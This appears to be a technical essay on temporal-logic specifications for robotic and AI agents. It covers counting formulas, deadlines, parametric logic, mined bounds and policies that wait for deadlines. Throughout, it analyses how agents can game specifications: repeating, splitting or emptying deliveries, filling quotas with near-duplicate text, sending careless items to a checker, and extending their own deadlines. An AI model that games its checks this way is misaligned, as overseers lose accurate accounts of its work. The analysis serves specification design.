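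A formula can also count one event several times. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* gives "enter location l₁ at least 3 times" as an example for its counting formula, but a robot that enters once and stays for three steps also satisfies the formula. *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, an older catalogue, counts "transitions to P-states" instead. If p means "the robot is in the room", a designer can count entries by replacing d in the nested formula with ¬p ∧ X p, which holds just before the robot enters (¬ means "not"). The robot can still satisfy this version by stepping back and forth across the threshold.

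The courier can also raise its count without doing more useful work.

| Way to raise the count | Example | Repair | Addition to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat an item | fetch parcel 1 back and deliver it again | distinctness | a proposition dᵢ for each parcel, and a clause for each set of n parcels |
| Split an item | turn one 6 kg parcel into three of 2 kg | minimum size | "weight ≥ 5 kg", joined to each d with "and" |
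| Deliver an empty item | deliver an empty box | minimum content | "the box contains what the recipient ordered", joined to each d with "and" |
| Undo an item | deliver a parcel and take it away again | persistence | G≤h pᵢ, where pᵢ means "parcel i is at its destination" |

Requiring n different items, when any n will do, makes a specification more complex than a simple count. Three different parcels can be chosen from ten in 120 ways. Even without a deadline, the automaton needs 57 states to track which parcels have arrived, compared with 4 for a simple count to three. If each parcel had its own trace, the formula could be written in cLTL+ as [F p, 3], counting parcels instead of robots. Parcels can be told apart by their numbers, but for paragraphs or bug reports, someone has to decide how different two items must be. A language model can also fill a quota with near-duplicates or empty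 text.

A minimum size adds no temporal operators or automaton states. It also guarantees a minimum amount of work, since n items of at least 5 kg weigh at least 5n kg. But a fixed threshold ignores smaller parcels that may be worth delivering. The weighted sums in Counting LTL can count these parcels for less. For example, three large parcels or fifteen small ones satisfy the constraint 5·#large + #small ≥ 15, so the courier gains nothing by splitting a large parcel into five small ones.

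A minimum weight doesn't confirm what an item is, because a brick could also pass. A specification can also require the steps that normally produce a useful item. The delivery driver's formula, for example, requires the driver to visit the right restaurant before the customer. This rules out going straight to the customer with an empty box, but it doesn't check that the driver still has the food on arrival.

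If a parcel has to stay for five steps, the automaton can't count a delivery made at step 10 until step 15. Waiting periods can overlap, so each parcel needs its own countdown. If parcels had to stay forever, the automaton could never confirm a delivery from a finite log.

A designer can avoid much of this by counting parcels at the deadline instead of deliveries along the way. "At step 10, at least three parcels are at their destinations" excludes repeated deliveries and any that the courier has undone by then. The automaton only has to check the condition once, at step 10, which takes 13 states instead of 29. However, this check also counts parcels that were already there when the courier started, and it allows the courier to remove them all at step 11. The designer therefore has to subtract the initial stock and add a persistence requirement that starts at the deadline.

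## How the deadline and the count are chosen

The deadline k in G(r → F≤k d) and the minimum count n in "at least n deliveries" can come from any of four sources, and each source can lead to a different mistake.

| Source of the number | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| the need behind the task | a blood sample spoils after 60 minutes | the courier may be unable to meet the deadline |
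| what the system can achieve | in a model, no request waits more than 9 steps | the recipient may need something quite different |
| past runs | last month's longest wait was 90 steps | the number includes last month's delays |
| what is still possible after a disruption | with the lift broken, the courier can arrive at step 12 at the earliest | repeated extensions can leave no real deadline |

The courier's deadline matters only because of the need behind it. That need may be a physical limit, as with the blood sample, or a limit in a contract or a law. Turning such a limit into a deadline still takes some arithmetic. If the sample has already spent 20 minutes on the ward, the courier has 40 minutes left, which is 2,400 steps at one step per second. Some counts also come from needs. For a repair that takes three bolts, n is 3, because two would be of little use.

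Many needs are vaguer than this. *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) lists requirements encountered in the car industry, including "better fuel-efficiency" and "signal should eventually settle". The engineers presumably had some settling time in mind, but nobody had worked out the figure. In such cases a designer tends to look at what the system can do.

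### Leaving the deadline as a variable

A model checker normally checks whether a system satisfies a formula. *Parametric Temporal Logic for Model Measuring* (Alur, Etessami and colleagues, 1999) lets the designer write G(r → F≤x d), where the deadline x is a variable. Its algorithm determines whether some value of x makes the formula true of every run of the system and, if so, finds the smallest such value.

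Suppose requests arrive only while the courier is idle or charging. A delivery takes 3 steps, and a charge takes 6 steps that the courier can't interrupt. A request that arrives just as charging starts waits 9 steps, and no request waits longer, so the smallest value of x is 9.

Any trace that satisfies F≤9 d also satisfies F≤10 d, so if one value of x works, every larger value does too. A checker can therefore find the smallest value that works by repeatedly halving the range, provided the range has a known upper limit. Tentrup and colleagues cite an upper limit proportional to n · 2^|φ|, where n is the number of states and |φ| the number of subformulas. If no value up to that limit works, none does. For 1,000 states and ten subformulas, n · 2^|φ| is about a million, and halving a range of that size takes about 20 checks.

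The algorithms need only polynomial space, like ordinary LTL model checking, so by this measure computing the number is no harder than getting a yes-or-no answer. Several natural extensions of the logic, though, make the problem undecidable. Durations can also be variables, as in "keep the door open for y steps", where the designer wants the largest y. But a formula can't use the same variable for a deadline and a duration, because that also makes the problem undecidable.

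With two deadlines there may be no single best answer. Suppose a courier serves two floors. If it goes to the first floor first, the first floor waits 3 steps and the second waits 8. If it goes to the second floor first, the first floor waits 9 steps and the second waits 4. The method of Alur and colleagues can minimise the larger wait, which favours 3 and 8, but that is the wrong choice if the second floor has the blood samples. The number of such trade-offs can grow exponentially with the number of deadlines. *Parametric LTL on Markov Chains* (Chakraborty and Katoen, 2014) gives a small random system with three deadlines and 16 ways to set them where lowering any one deadline means raising another.

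### The best deadline against an environment

Measuring a model this way assumes that the courier's behaviour is already fixed. If the designer still has to choose a controller, the smallest deadline is the one the best controller can guarantee, whatever the environment does. *Optimal Bounds in Parametric LTL Games* (Zimmermann, 2012) gives an example in which, each round, an opponent requests one or both of two resources and the controller can grant only one. The controller answers every request within 9 steps by alternating between the two resources.

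Deciding whether any bound works takes doubly exponential time, and finding the best bound seems to be harder. Zimmermann claimed a doubly exponential algorithm for finding the best bound in a conference paper, but later found a mistake in the proof and replaced the algorithm with a triply exponential one. The best bound can be doubly exponential in the size of the problem, so for some specifications the optimal deadline is longer than a human lifetime.

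Tentrup and colleagues bring the running time back to doubly exponential by accepting an answer up to twice the optimum. They reuse the coloured blocks from the prompt-eventually operator.

1. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, check whether some controller satisfies the coloured formula with blocks of at most k steps. Suppose this first succeeds at k = 5.
2. A controller that guaranteed a bound of 4 could have used blocks of 4 steps, and the search would have succeeded earlier. The best bound is therefore at least 5.
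3. Blocks of at most 5 steps guarantee a response within 10 steps, so the best bound is at most 10, and the algorithm returns 10.

They argue that an approximation is often good enough, because the exact optimum depends on how finely the model divides time. That seems right for small errors but less convincing when the result is off by a factor of two. If the best guarantee is 5 minutes and the algorithm returns 10, using shorter time steps won't close the gap, and a recipient who needs the parcel within 8 minutes will wrongly conclude that no controller can deliver it in time.

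Showing that a bound is the tightest possible also takes longer than meeting it. In the experiment with six resources, the tool took 72 seconds to find the 12-state controller with a bound of 2 steps, and 1,009 seconds to show that no 8-state controller achieves the same bound.

### Five deliveries at even odds

When success depends partly on luck, a worst-case calculation may give no deadline. Suppose the courier has to make five deliveries, and each step produces one with probability 0.5. The first attempt ends at step 1, so a deadline of k steps allows k attempts.

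Let q(m, k) be the probability of making m more deliveries within k steps. The next step either succeeds or fails, so

q(m, k) = ½ q(m − 1, k − 1) + ½ q(m, k − 1),

with q(0, k) = 1, and q(m, 0) = 0 for m ≥ 1. This is also the probability of at least m heads in k tosses of a fair coin.

| Deadline | Probability of five deliveries in time | Slack | Average steps left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 0 | 0 |
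| 10 | 62.3% | 5 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 96.2% | 11 | 6.1 |
| 19 | 99.0% | 14 | 9.0 |
| 24 | 99.9% | 19 | 14.0 |

Each delivery takes two steps on average, so the mean completion time for five deliveries is 10 steps. A courier that never wastes a step still misses a 10-step deadline in 38% of runs. For it to finish on time in at least 95% of runs, the deadline has to be 16 steps, because 15 steps give only 94.1%.

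Every run gets the extra six steps, so a fixed deadline that is safe for unlucky runs is loose for lucky ones. About one run in 32 succeeds five times in a row and finishes at step 5, with 11 steps to spare. Even an average run has about six steps left over, which the courier could also spend waiting.

Counts have the same problem. The courier averages 8 deliveries in 16 steps, but a designer who wants 95% certainty can require only 5. In 10 steps it averages 5, and the designer can require only 2, since the probability of at least 3 deliveries is just 94.5%.

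No finite deadline guarantees completion here. Chakraborty and Katoen show that for any finite random system, a map of the possible moves is enough to determine whether such a deadline exists. The shortest path to the goal gives the earliest possible completion. If the system can loop without reaching the goal, no deadline is certain to be met; otherwise, the longest path gives the smallest deadline that is. The designer therefore has to choose a probability of finishing in time, and the deadline grows without limit as that probability approaches 1.

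The right probability depends on how often the task recurs. If the courier gets a batch of five every week, a 16-step deadline gives it only a 13% chance of meeting all 52 deadlines in a year. Raising that chance to 95% requires a 24-step deadline.

Choosing a safe deadline also requires knowing the success rate. If each step actually succeeds with probability 0.4, the courier meets the 16-step deadline in 83% of runs instead of 96%, and the safe deadline is 21 steps. *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (Lin, Yüksel and colleagues, 2024) uses a cautious version of the calculation for q to keep the agent above a required satisfaction probability from the first episode of learning. The agent doesn't know the exact probabilities, but it knows which outcomes have a probability of at least 1 − ε. At each step the calculation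 assigns the remaining probability to the worst possible outcome, which gives a lower bound on the chance of finishing in the time left. A designer could use the same lower bound to choose k, but this would leave more slack whenever the environment is more favorable than assumed.

### Bounds mined from recorded runs

Often the analyst has only a log and no model to calculate with. *Monitoring Parametric Temporal Logic*, by Faymonville, Finkbeiner and Peled, shows how to take a formula with a variable deadline and compute the smallest deadline for which a recorded trace satisfies it. For G(r → F≤x d), this is the longest wait in the log from an r to the next d, and a monitor can track it with a few counters while the system runs. For general formulas with several variables, the paper proves that no monitor can work with so little memory, so the analyst has to store the whole trace.

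Even in the simple case, an open request makes the deadline x hard to choose. In the log of the three couriers, the longest completed wait was 100 steps, but the last request was still open after 800. No value of x fits this log, because on a finite trace the delivery has to appear before the log ends. Leaving out the open request gives x = 100, but the courier has already taken eight times that long. Dropping unfinished jobs is an easy mistake, and it removes the longest waits from the data.

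Asarin, Donzé and colleagues (2012), in *Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties*, extended the idea to signal temporal logic (STL). In parametric STL, both the time limits and the thresholds on measured values can be variables. Each variable has a polarity, which is positive if raising the variable makes the formula easier to satisfy and negative if it makes it harder. In F[a,b] d, the deadline b has positive polarity and the earliest time a has negative polarity.

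Because of polarity, if a formula with several variables holds for one setting, it also holds for every looser one, and if it fails, it also fails for every tighter one. Each test therefore settles a whole region of settings, and the search can concentrate on the boundary between success and failure. Asarin and colleagues tried this on a formula that required a disturbed signal to return below a threshold within one period and stay there for another. An exact algebraic method took 84 seconds on a signal of 16 samples and ran out of time on 32, while the boundary search handled all 1,024 samples.

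Not every parametric formula is monotonic. A courier that delivers only at step 12 satisfies F[s+5, s+10] d when s is from 2 to 7, but not when s is smaller or larger, because raising s moves the whole interval. *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* notes that no algorithm can determine for every parametric formula whether it is monotonic.

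​ That paper, from 2015, therefore proves monotonicity only for a subset of such formulas.

Jin and colleagues apply parametric STL to simulation models of engines and gearboxes. Their procedure guards against logs that contain only easy cases.

1. Find the tightest values that all the recorded simulations satisfy.
2. Search for an input that makes the model violate the resulting formula.
3. If the search finds one, add the new simulation to the record and start again. Otherwise stop.

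The slides *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Models* give the example result "Settling Time is 6.3 ms". This is a well-tested estimate, not a proven one, because the search in the second step can miss the worst input. Jin and colleagues recommend the method for old, undocumented code and for finding bugs. To look for unwanted oscillation, for instance, they try to mine a settling time, which drives the search towards inputs where the signal settles late or never. They found a bug this way in a prototype controller for a diesel engine, and a designer confirmed it.

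### Past slowness in a mined bound

The figure of 6.3 milliseconds describes what the engine does, but the simulations contain no information about whether that is fast enough. Asarin and colleagues describe their setting as learning from positive examples, meaning that the analyst sees traces that occurred and nobody supplies examples of unacceptable ones. The log doesn't show whether a wait annoyed the recipient or went unnoticed.

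Suppose the courier normally delivers within 12 steps, but once took 90 because a ladder blocked the corridor. The deadline mined from its log is then 90 steps. If the office buys a faster courier and gives it this deadline, the new courier could take 90 steps on every delivery and still meet it. Mining again a year later wouldn't correct this, because a log of 90-step deliveries yields a deadline of 90. Mined counts have the same problem, because the minimum is set by the past week with the fewest deliveries, which may be the week when the courier was in for repair.

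A mined bound can also be too tight. If 20 past runs and the next one all happen under the same conditions, the next run has up to a 1 in 21 chance of being slower than all the others. Asarin and colleagues point out that values well inside the satisfied region may be safer, but that choosing them conflicts with tightness. An analyst could leave out the day of the ladder and then add a margin, but both steps require the people who need the parcels to judge which delays are acceptable.

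### Extending a deadline by the least amount

A sensible deadline can become impossible to meet, for example because the lift breaks down. In *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis*, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2022) describe a planner that changes the time limits as little as possible while still doing the tasks. It may widen the interval of an "eventually" task or shorten the interval of an "always" task. The penalty for each change is the number of steps added or removed, divided by the largest change that the user allows. A task that needs a larger change gets a penalty of 1, and the planner drops it. The planner minimises the average penalty over all tasks.

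In one case study, a simulated robot had to visit region A, stay in region C and then visit region B, but it couldn't do all three on time. The largest allowed change was the length of the original interval.

| Task | Original steps | Relaxed steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| visit A | 32 to 42 | 28 to 42 | 4/11 |
| stay in C | 47 to 67 | 53 to 67 | 6/21 |
| visit B | 77 to 87 | 77 to 89 | 2/11 |

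The average cost is 0.277. Buyukkocak and Aksaray compared this with plans that maximise temporal robustness, the margin by which events can shift in time. One of those plans reached B eight steps late and stayed in C for only 7 of the 21 steps, with a cost of 0.465. It also took 1,119 seconds to compute instead of 39. Temporal robustness depends only on the worst violation, so improving the other tasks does not raise it. A visit at the last permitted step and a visit one step too late also both score 0.

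In a second test, the robust planner failed all three tasks because it tried to limit the delay on one impossible task. The relaxing planner dropped that task and finished the other two on time.

The smallest extension that makes a task possible may still leave success unlikely. Suppose the courier with five deliveries has a deadline of step 10 and has made only one by step 8. It needs at least four more steps, so the smallest extension moves the deadline to step 12. But the chance of four successes in a row is 1 in 16, so the courier will almost certainly need another extension. To give it a 95% chance of finishing, the new deadline has to be step 21. Buyukkocak and Aksaray avoid this problem because their simulated robot moves exactly as planned.

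### Who may relax a deadline

If the courier may extend its deadline whenever it is about to miss it, it can never violate the requirement, and F≤k d becomes F d again. A cap on extensions prevents this only if it is based on the original interval. If each extension may be as long as the current interval, the interval can double every time, much like the waits of the ever-slower courier.

Lin and colleagues use a stricter rule, which subtracts a delay in one task from the time allowed for the others. In their example, a taxi has 20 minutes to take a customer to A and then 60 minutes to pick up food from B. If it reaches A after 30 minutes, it has 50 left for B. An agent can safely apply this rule by itself if only the total time matters, but the customer may also care about arriving ten minutes late.

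Who may relax a deadline should probably depend on why it exists. Nobody can relax a deadline set by how long a blood sample lasts, because the blood would spoil before a later delivery. Recipients can waive a deadline set for their own convenience, and both parties to a contract can agree to change one in it. An engineer can revise a deadline that came from a model if the model turns out to be wrong. When a deadline can move, the agent can work out the smallest workable extension and propose it, but someone else should decide whether to accept it, ideally with evidence of the disruption that doesn't come from the agent alone. The log should also keep the original deadline so that a delivery after it still counts as late.

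Averaging all tasks equally also affects which tasks a planner drops. A newsletter counts as much as a blood sample, so the planner may drop the sample because the newsletter is easier to keep. The user can set the tolerances, but the metric has no separate weight for importance. To protect important tasks, a designer would have to add one or exempt those tasks from relaxation.

### Bounds that are too tight or too loose

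A learning agent has nothing to aim for if no policy can meet the deadline, as the fridge example showed. A deadline that the agent can meet only by hurrying may do more damage. Suppose the courier can also drive fast, which raises its chance of a delivery from 0.5 to 0.8 per step but adds a 1% chance per step of hitting someone. The specification requires five deliveries by the deadline with at least 95% probability but doesn't cover collisions.

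| Deadline | Careful driving | Fast driving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 62.3% | 99.4% |
| 16 steps | 96.2% | over 99.9% |

With a deadline of 10, the courier has to drive fast for at least part of the job. If it drives fast throughout, it has about a 6% chance of hitting someone before the fifth delivery. With a deadline of 16, careful driving is enough. The longer deadline helps only because the specification sets a threshold for the satisfaction probability. A courier that maximises that probability would drive fast under either deadline, so the ban on collisions has to be a separate requirement.

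A count that is too high does similar harm. A courier that must deliver ten parcels when only six are ready can comply only by splitting parcels or sending empty boxes.

The harm from a loose deadline is mostly waiting, which may matter very little for a newsletter and a great deal for a blood sample. A loose deadline also delays the discovery of a breakdown, because the breakdown shows up as a violation only after the deadline passes. A designer should therefore choose a looser deadline when waiting does little harm and hurrying is dangerous, though extending it past the point where a delivery becomes worthless has no value.

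A deadline that is too tight is easier to notice than one that is too loose, because it produces violations, complaints and requests for more time. A loose deadline leaves no violations in the log, so nobody is prompted to revise it. If designers change deadlines only after a miss, the deadlines can only get longer. To catch a loose deadline, somebody has to ask the recipients or check how early deliveries usually arrive. Checking arrival times works only if the courier doesn't wait for the deadline.

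## When the best policy waits for the deadline and stops at the minimum

A courier that must deliver within ten steps (F≤10 d) can do so at any step from 0 to 10. A courier that must make at least three deliveries can make three or thirty. Under a yes-or-no specification, all traces that satisfy the obligation score the same, so the specification gives the courier no reason to hurry, wait, stop or carry on. Its choice among these traces depends on the effort the work takes, discounting, the chance that an attempt fails, and what other agents might do.

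If a courier's deliveries never fail and it only maximises its probability of satisfying the specification, it is indifferent between delivering and waiting until step 10, the last permitted step. Under F d, it is always indifferent. A courier that always breaks ties by waiting therefore delivers at step 10 here, but never delivers under F d.

If deliveries can fail, the ties disappear and the courier should start early. With a success rate of 0.5 per step, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.1% for ten attempts and 3.1% for five. If a checker may reject some items, a courier that cares only about meeting a minimum count should submit as many as it can. A preference for the last moment or the smallest number must therefore have another source, and the obvious one is a penalty for work.

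### Ten steps, a cost of 1 and a penalty of 20

Suppose the courier has 10 steps to make one delivery. Each step allows one attempt, which costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.5. Missing the deadline costs 20. Let C(k) be the lowest expected cost when k steps remain and the parcel is still undelivered. Then C(0) = 20, and

C(k) = min{1 + ½ C(k − 1), C(k − 1)}.

The first option is to attempt a delivery now, and the second is to wait. Attempting is better whenever C(k − 1) is above 2. The solution is C(k) = 2 + 18/2ᵏ, which is always above 2, so the courier starts at once. With 10 steps left, though, waiting one step would raise the expected cost by only 18/1,024, or about 0.018.

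Now suppose that after each step, including the last, there is a 10% chance that someone lifts the task, because a colleague takes the parcel or the recipient cancels the request. Every future cost then counts only if the task is still there:

C(k) = min{1 + 0.45 C(k − 1), 0.9 C(k − 1)}.

| Steps left | Expected cost of attempting now | Expected cost of waiting one step | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
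| 1 | 10.00 | 18.00 | attempt |
| 2 | 5.50 | 9.00 | attempt |
| 3 | 3.48 | 4.95 | attempt |
| 4 | 2.56 | 3.13 | attempt |
| 5 | 2.15 | 2.31 | attempt |
| 6 | 1.97 | 1.94 | wait |
| 10 | 1.64 | 1.27 | wait |

The courier waits until 5 steps remain. It misses the deadline if nobody lifts the task and all five attempts fail, which has probability 0.9⁵ × 0.45⁵, or about 1.1%. If it had started at once, the probability would have been 0.45¹⁰, or about 0.03%. Waiting makes a miss about 32 times as likely but lowers the expected cost from 1.82 to 1.27.

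| Chance per step that someone lifts the task | Steps left when the courier starts | Chance of a miss | Chance of a miss if nobody lifts the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 9 | 0.18% | 0.20% |
| 5% | 7 | 0.47% | 0.78% |
| 10% | 5 | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| 20% | 4 | 0.67% | 6.3% |

Even a 1% chance of help makes the courier skip a step. The overall chance of a miss falls again at 20% only because, in about three quarters of runs, the task is gone before the courier starts. If the courier is wrong about its colleagues, the last column is the relevant one. A courier that expects a 10% chance of help at each step but never gets any misses 3.1% of its deadlines instead of 0.1%.

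Whether this waiting is a fault depends on how bad a miss really is. If the right penalty is 20, the courier is saving effort that would often have been wasted, and the designer should probably be pleased. If the right penalty for a late blood sample is 200, the courier's plan has a true expected loss of 3.23, compared with 1.89 for starting at once. Raising the penalty makes the courier start earlier, but only gradually. At 200 it starts with 8 steps left, and the penalty has to exceed about 536 before it starts immediately.

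More reliable couriers wait longer. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, the courier makes its first attempt when 3 steps are left. If attempts never fail, attempting now costs 1 and waiting a step before attempting costs 0.9 on average, so the courier waits until the last step. It never misses, and its expected cost is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39.

### Discounting can push either way

A discount factor γ has the same effect in the recursion as a chance of 1 − γ that someone lifts the task. So a courier that nobody ever helps skips the first step if it discounts with γ = 0.99, and waits until 5 steps remain if γ = 0.9. Since nobody lifts its task, the last column of the table gives its chance of a miss.

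That holds when the designer applies a penalty at the deadline. The designer could instead give a reward of 20 at the moment of delivery and no penalty for a miss. Without discounting, the two schemes differ only by a constant and lead to the same behaviour. With discounting, an earlier reward is worth more, so the courier starts at once for every value of γ. If the designer gives the reward at the deadline, regardless of when the delivery happened, the incentive to wait returns. The choice of reward scheme can therefore change whether the courier starts early or late, even when the formula and γ stay the same.

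### A batch of seven when five are enough

Minimum counts lead to a similar calculation. Suppose the specification requires five accepted items, and a checker accepts each item with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The agent has to submit all its items at once. Each item costs 1 to make, and having fewer than five accepted costs 20. For a batch of b items,

expected cost = b + 20 × (probability that the checker accepts fewer than five).

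| Items submitted | Chance of failure | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41.0% | 13.19 |
| 6 | 11.4% | 8.29 |
| 7 | 2.6% | 7.51 |
| 8 | 0.5% | 8.10 |

The best batch is 7. The seventh item lowers the chance of failure by 8.9 percentage points, which is worth 1.77. The eighth lowers it by only 2.1 points, which is worth 0.41, less than the item costs. If the checker accepted everything, the best batch would be 5. The agent makes the two extra items in case some are rejected. With a batch of 7, the recipient gets more than five good items 85% of the time because the agent is uncertain how many will be accepted.

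A batch of 7 is best for any penalty between about 11 and 48. If the penalty is below about 6.8, the agent does best to submit nothing and accept the failure.

An agent that has time to see results before the deadline can avoid most of the surplus. If there is time for a second batch after the agent sees the results of the first, the best first batch is 5, the minimum, and the agent makes more only if the checker rejects some. The expected cost falls to 6.03 and the chance of failure to 0.6%. With unlimited time and a verdict after every item, the agent stops once five items are accepted, after making 5.6 on average.

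The agent may also be able to make worse items at lower cost. Suppose a careless item costs 0.5 and the checker accepts it with probability 0.6. The best careless batch has 13 items and an expected cost of 7.14, which is lower than the expected cost of 7 careful items. An agent minimising its cost would therefore send the checker nearly twice as many items, and about five of them would be bad.

### Labour games and the last permitted step

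The timing example used a fixed probability to represent everyone else, whereas Schiavone and colleagues model the other agents explicitly. In their labour game, a group has to complete U units of work within T steps, where T is greater than U. At each step, every agent either works, which completes one unit and lowers that agent's payoff by a fixed amount, or idles, which leaves its payoff unchanged. If the group has completed fewer than U units after T steps, every agent receives a failure penalty larger than the payoff lost by completing one unit. The agents can't talk to each other, but they can see who works.

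An agent's labour capacity is its failure penalty divided by its cost per unit. An agent with a penalty of 12 and a cost of 1 would do up to 12 units by itself rather than let the task fail. The main theorem is about an agent that has a capacity of at least U and doesn't know the others' costs and penalties.

1. The agent's work costs the same at every step, so it loses nothing by idling while more than U steps remain.
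2. During that time another agent may do some of the work, which would save it the cost.
3. It therefore idles until exactly U steps remain and then works at every step.
4. Each unit that someone else completes lets it idle for one step more.
5. In every case, the last unit falls on the last permitted step.

Schiavone and colleagues call this critical completion. If a task requires six units of work (U = 6) within 20 steps (T = 20), an agent working alone idles for 14 steps and works for six. If two agents are each able to do the whole job alone, both start with six steps left and complete two units in the first of them. Each has now seen the other work, which under the theory counts as a promise of more work. Together they need only two steps for the remaining four units, so both idle for three steps and work for the last two.

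Agents that can't do the whole job alone never start. Two agents with a capacity of four units each would both gain if each did three, but the task fails because neither will go first, knowing its effort would be wasted if the other did nothing.

Schiavone and colleagues conclude from the theorem that several agents with a burdensome task and no hard deadline will procrastinate forever. This follows almost immediately in their model, because without a final step no agent ever incurs the failure penalty, and idling carries no penalty of its own. It wouldn't follow if the unfinished task did some damage at every step, as an uncollected rubbish bin does.

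### Testing the premises

The argument depends on the possibility of help. Schiavone and colleagues note that for an agent alone in the game, all time steps are "equally favourable", because work always costs the same. An agent certain to be alone must start by the time U steps remain, but any earlier schedule is just as good. Similarly, the courier whose attempts never fail is indifferent about timing without help, but waits for the last step if there is any chance of help. Critical completion by a single agent is therefore evidence about what that agent expects from others, or about how it breaks ties.

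Another premise is that every attempt at a unit of work succeeds. If each attempt succeeded with probability 0.9, an agent that started six units with six steps left would meet the deadline only 53% of the time. An agent facing a large penalty for failure would then start earlier, as the courier did, and would often finish before the deadline.

The theorem also relies on the agents knowing little about each other. If one of the two capable agents knew that its partner would start with six steps left, it could sit out that step. Its partner would then have five units and five steps left and would have to do all the remaining work, so the idle agent would do no units instead of three. If both tried this, neither could finish alone, and the job might fail. This is the game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way.

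To test the theory, Schiavone and colleagues trained four agents with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each agent had its own policy and was trained without discounting the future. The job took 10 to 12 units. Two of the agents had enough capacity to do all of it, while the others had capacities of 6 and 2. Results were averaged over four training runs. After about 10,000 games, the agents almost always completed the job, at or near the last step. The two strong agents did about half the work each, and the weaker ones worked less than once per game on average.

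The strong agents learned to finish late, since they could have finished with 7 to 10 steps to spare by working together from the start. But the time limit was only 2 to 4 steps longer than an agent working alone would have needed, so these experiments don't test whether agents use up the whole time limit even when it is far longer than the work requires.

As a remedy, Schiavone and colleagues cut the cost of each agent's first unit by 90%. The weaker agents then did about one unit per game, which left somewhat less work for the strong ones, but the group still tended to finish at the last step. Telling every agent the others' costs also got the weaker agents to contribute, but more games failed, which Schiavone and colleagues think is probably due to the game of chicken.

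Groups of language models only partly fit the theory. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents put off claiming unattractive steps of a project even though they knew the cut-off. But in *Worse Together* (2026), sixteen-agent teams of one model usually attempted nothing in the final third of an episode, when they should have been busiest according to the theory.

### Earning a reward while meeting a required probability

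Many agents have a main objective besides satisfying the specification. A designer might ask a courier to collect as much air-quality data as possible while completing its deliveries on time with probability at least 0.7. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2021) treats such problems as constrained MDPs, in which the agent optimises one expected total while keeping another within a limit. The satisfaction probability fits this form because it is the expected value of a reward that is 1 if the trace satisfies the specification and 0 otherwise.

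Suppose the courier has two policies. The delivery policy meets the deadline in 95% of runs and collects 2 units of data. The data policy collects 10 units but meets the deadline in only 10% of runs, by accident. Before each run, the courier tosses a weighted coin to choose between them. To meet the deadline in 70% of runs, it has to choose the delivery policy about 71% of the time, and it then collects 4.35 units on average. If it chose the delivery policy more often, it would meet the deadline more often but collect less data on average.

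The same reasoning shows that the best policy usually lands exactly on the required level.

1. Let a policy satisfy the specification with a probability above the required level.
2. Replace it in a small fraction of runs with the policy that earns the most when nothing constrains it.
3. If the fraction is small enough, the mixture still meets the requirement, and it earns more.
4. The original policy was therefore not the best one.

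The exception is when the highest-earning policy already meets the requirement, because step 3 then yields no gain. This argument also explains why the best policy may have to be random.

Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo trained a simulated robot to minimise its movement penalties while satisfying timed tasks with a required probability. In one task, it had to reach a corner region by step 7 and stay for another step. In another, it had to keep revisiting two regions so that, from any moment, it would reach each within two steps. *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2023), by Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues, uses a robot with noisy information about its position. The robot had to reach place a or place b, and if it entered b it had to go on to c. Staying at b earned a higher reward but broke the rule.

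| Task | Required probability | Achieved probability |
|---|---|---|
| reach the corner region in time | 0.5 | 0.501 |
| reach the corner region in time | 0.9 | 0.897 |
| keep revisiting two regions | 0.7 | 0.702 |
| reach a or b | 0.5 | 0.49 to 0.52 |
| reach a or b | 0.7 | 0.69 to 0.72 |
| reach a or b | 0.9 | 0.89 to 0.92 |

In the task with a and b, the ranges come from different settings of the algorithm. The robot's reward fell from about 1.3 to 1.1 to 0.9 as the required probability rose. When the required probability was 0.8, the robot went to a and stayed there in most runs, but in the rest it stayed at b for the higher reward. In another task, with a hidden obstacle, the robot occasionally ignored the specification.

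The learning method partly explains this. It penalizes violations, lowering the penalty while the robot satisfies the specification often enough and raising it again when satisfaction drops too far. The final policy picks at random among the policies learned during training, including some learned when the penalty was low.

### Cautious agents and agents that switch

An agent that doesn't know its environment well may keep its chance of success far above the required level. In *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning*, Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya (2021) let a robot roam for reward only while it is still likely enough to finish its task. Like Lin and colleagues, they assume that each move towards the goal succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, and here a failed move leaves the robot at most one move further from the goal.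 A robot d moves from the goal with k steps left can fail up to (k − d)/2 moves, rounded down, and still finish in time, which gives a lower bound on its chance of doing so.

For a robot five moves from its goal and ε = 0.1, the bound gives these latest safe departures:

| Required probability | Steps that must remain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 13 |

A higher required probability therefore acts like an earlier deadline for setting off. In the experiment, the robot had to pick up a parcel, deliver it and return to base, with 20 steps for each stage, and it earned reward by monitoring certain cells. With the correct ε of 0.1, requirements of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 led to success rates of 54.1%, 69.0% and 83.9%. When the robot assumed an ε of 0.2, twice the true value, the rates rose to 93.6%, 98.1% and 99.0%, and its reward fell by about a quarter to a third. The robot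 exceeded the requirements by this much because it assumed its moves were less reliable than they were, much as pessimism led to the two extra items in the batch of 7.

Lin and colleagues use the same delivery task but make the robot choose between two policies before each episode. One heads straight for completion of the task, and the other only maximises reward. The robot chooses the task policy with probability

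min(1, required probability ÷ lower estimate of the task policy's success rate).

The lower estimate comes from past episodes and allows for chance in a small sample. Suppose the task policy never fails and the required probability is 0.7. After 20 successes in 20 episodes, the estimate is 0.75, and the robot follows the task policy 93% of the time. After 200 successes in 200 episodes, the estimate is 0.97, and the robot follows the policy 72% of the time, so it completes the task less often as evidence accumulates.

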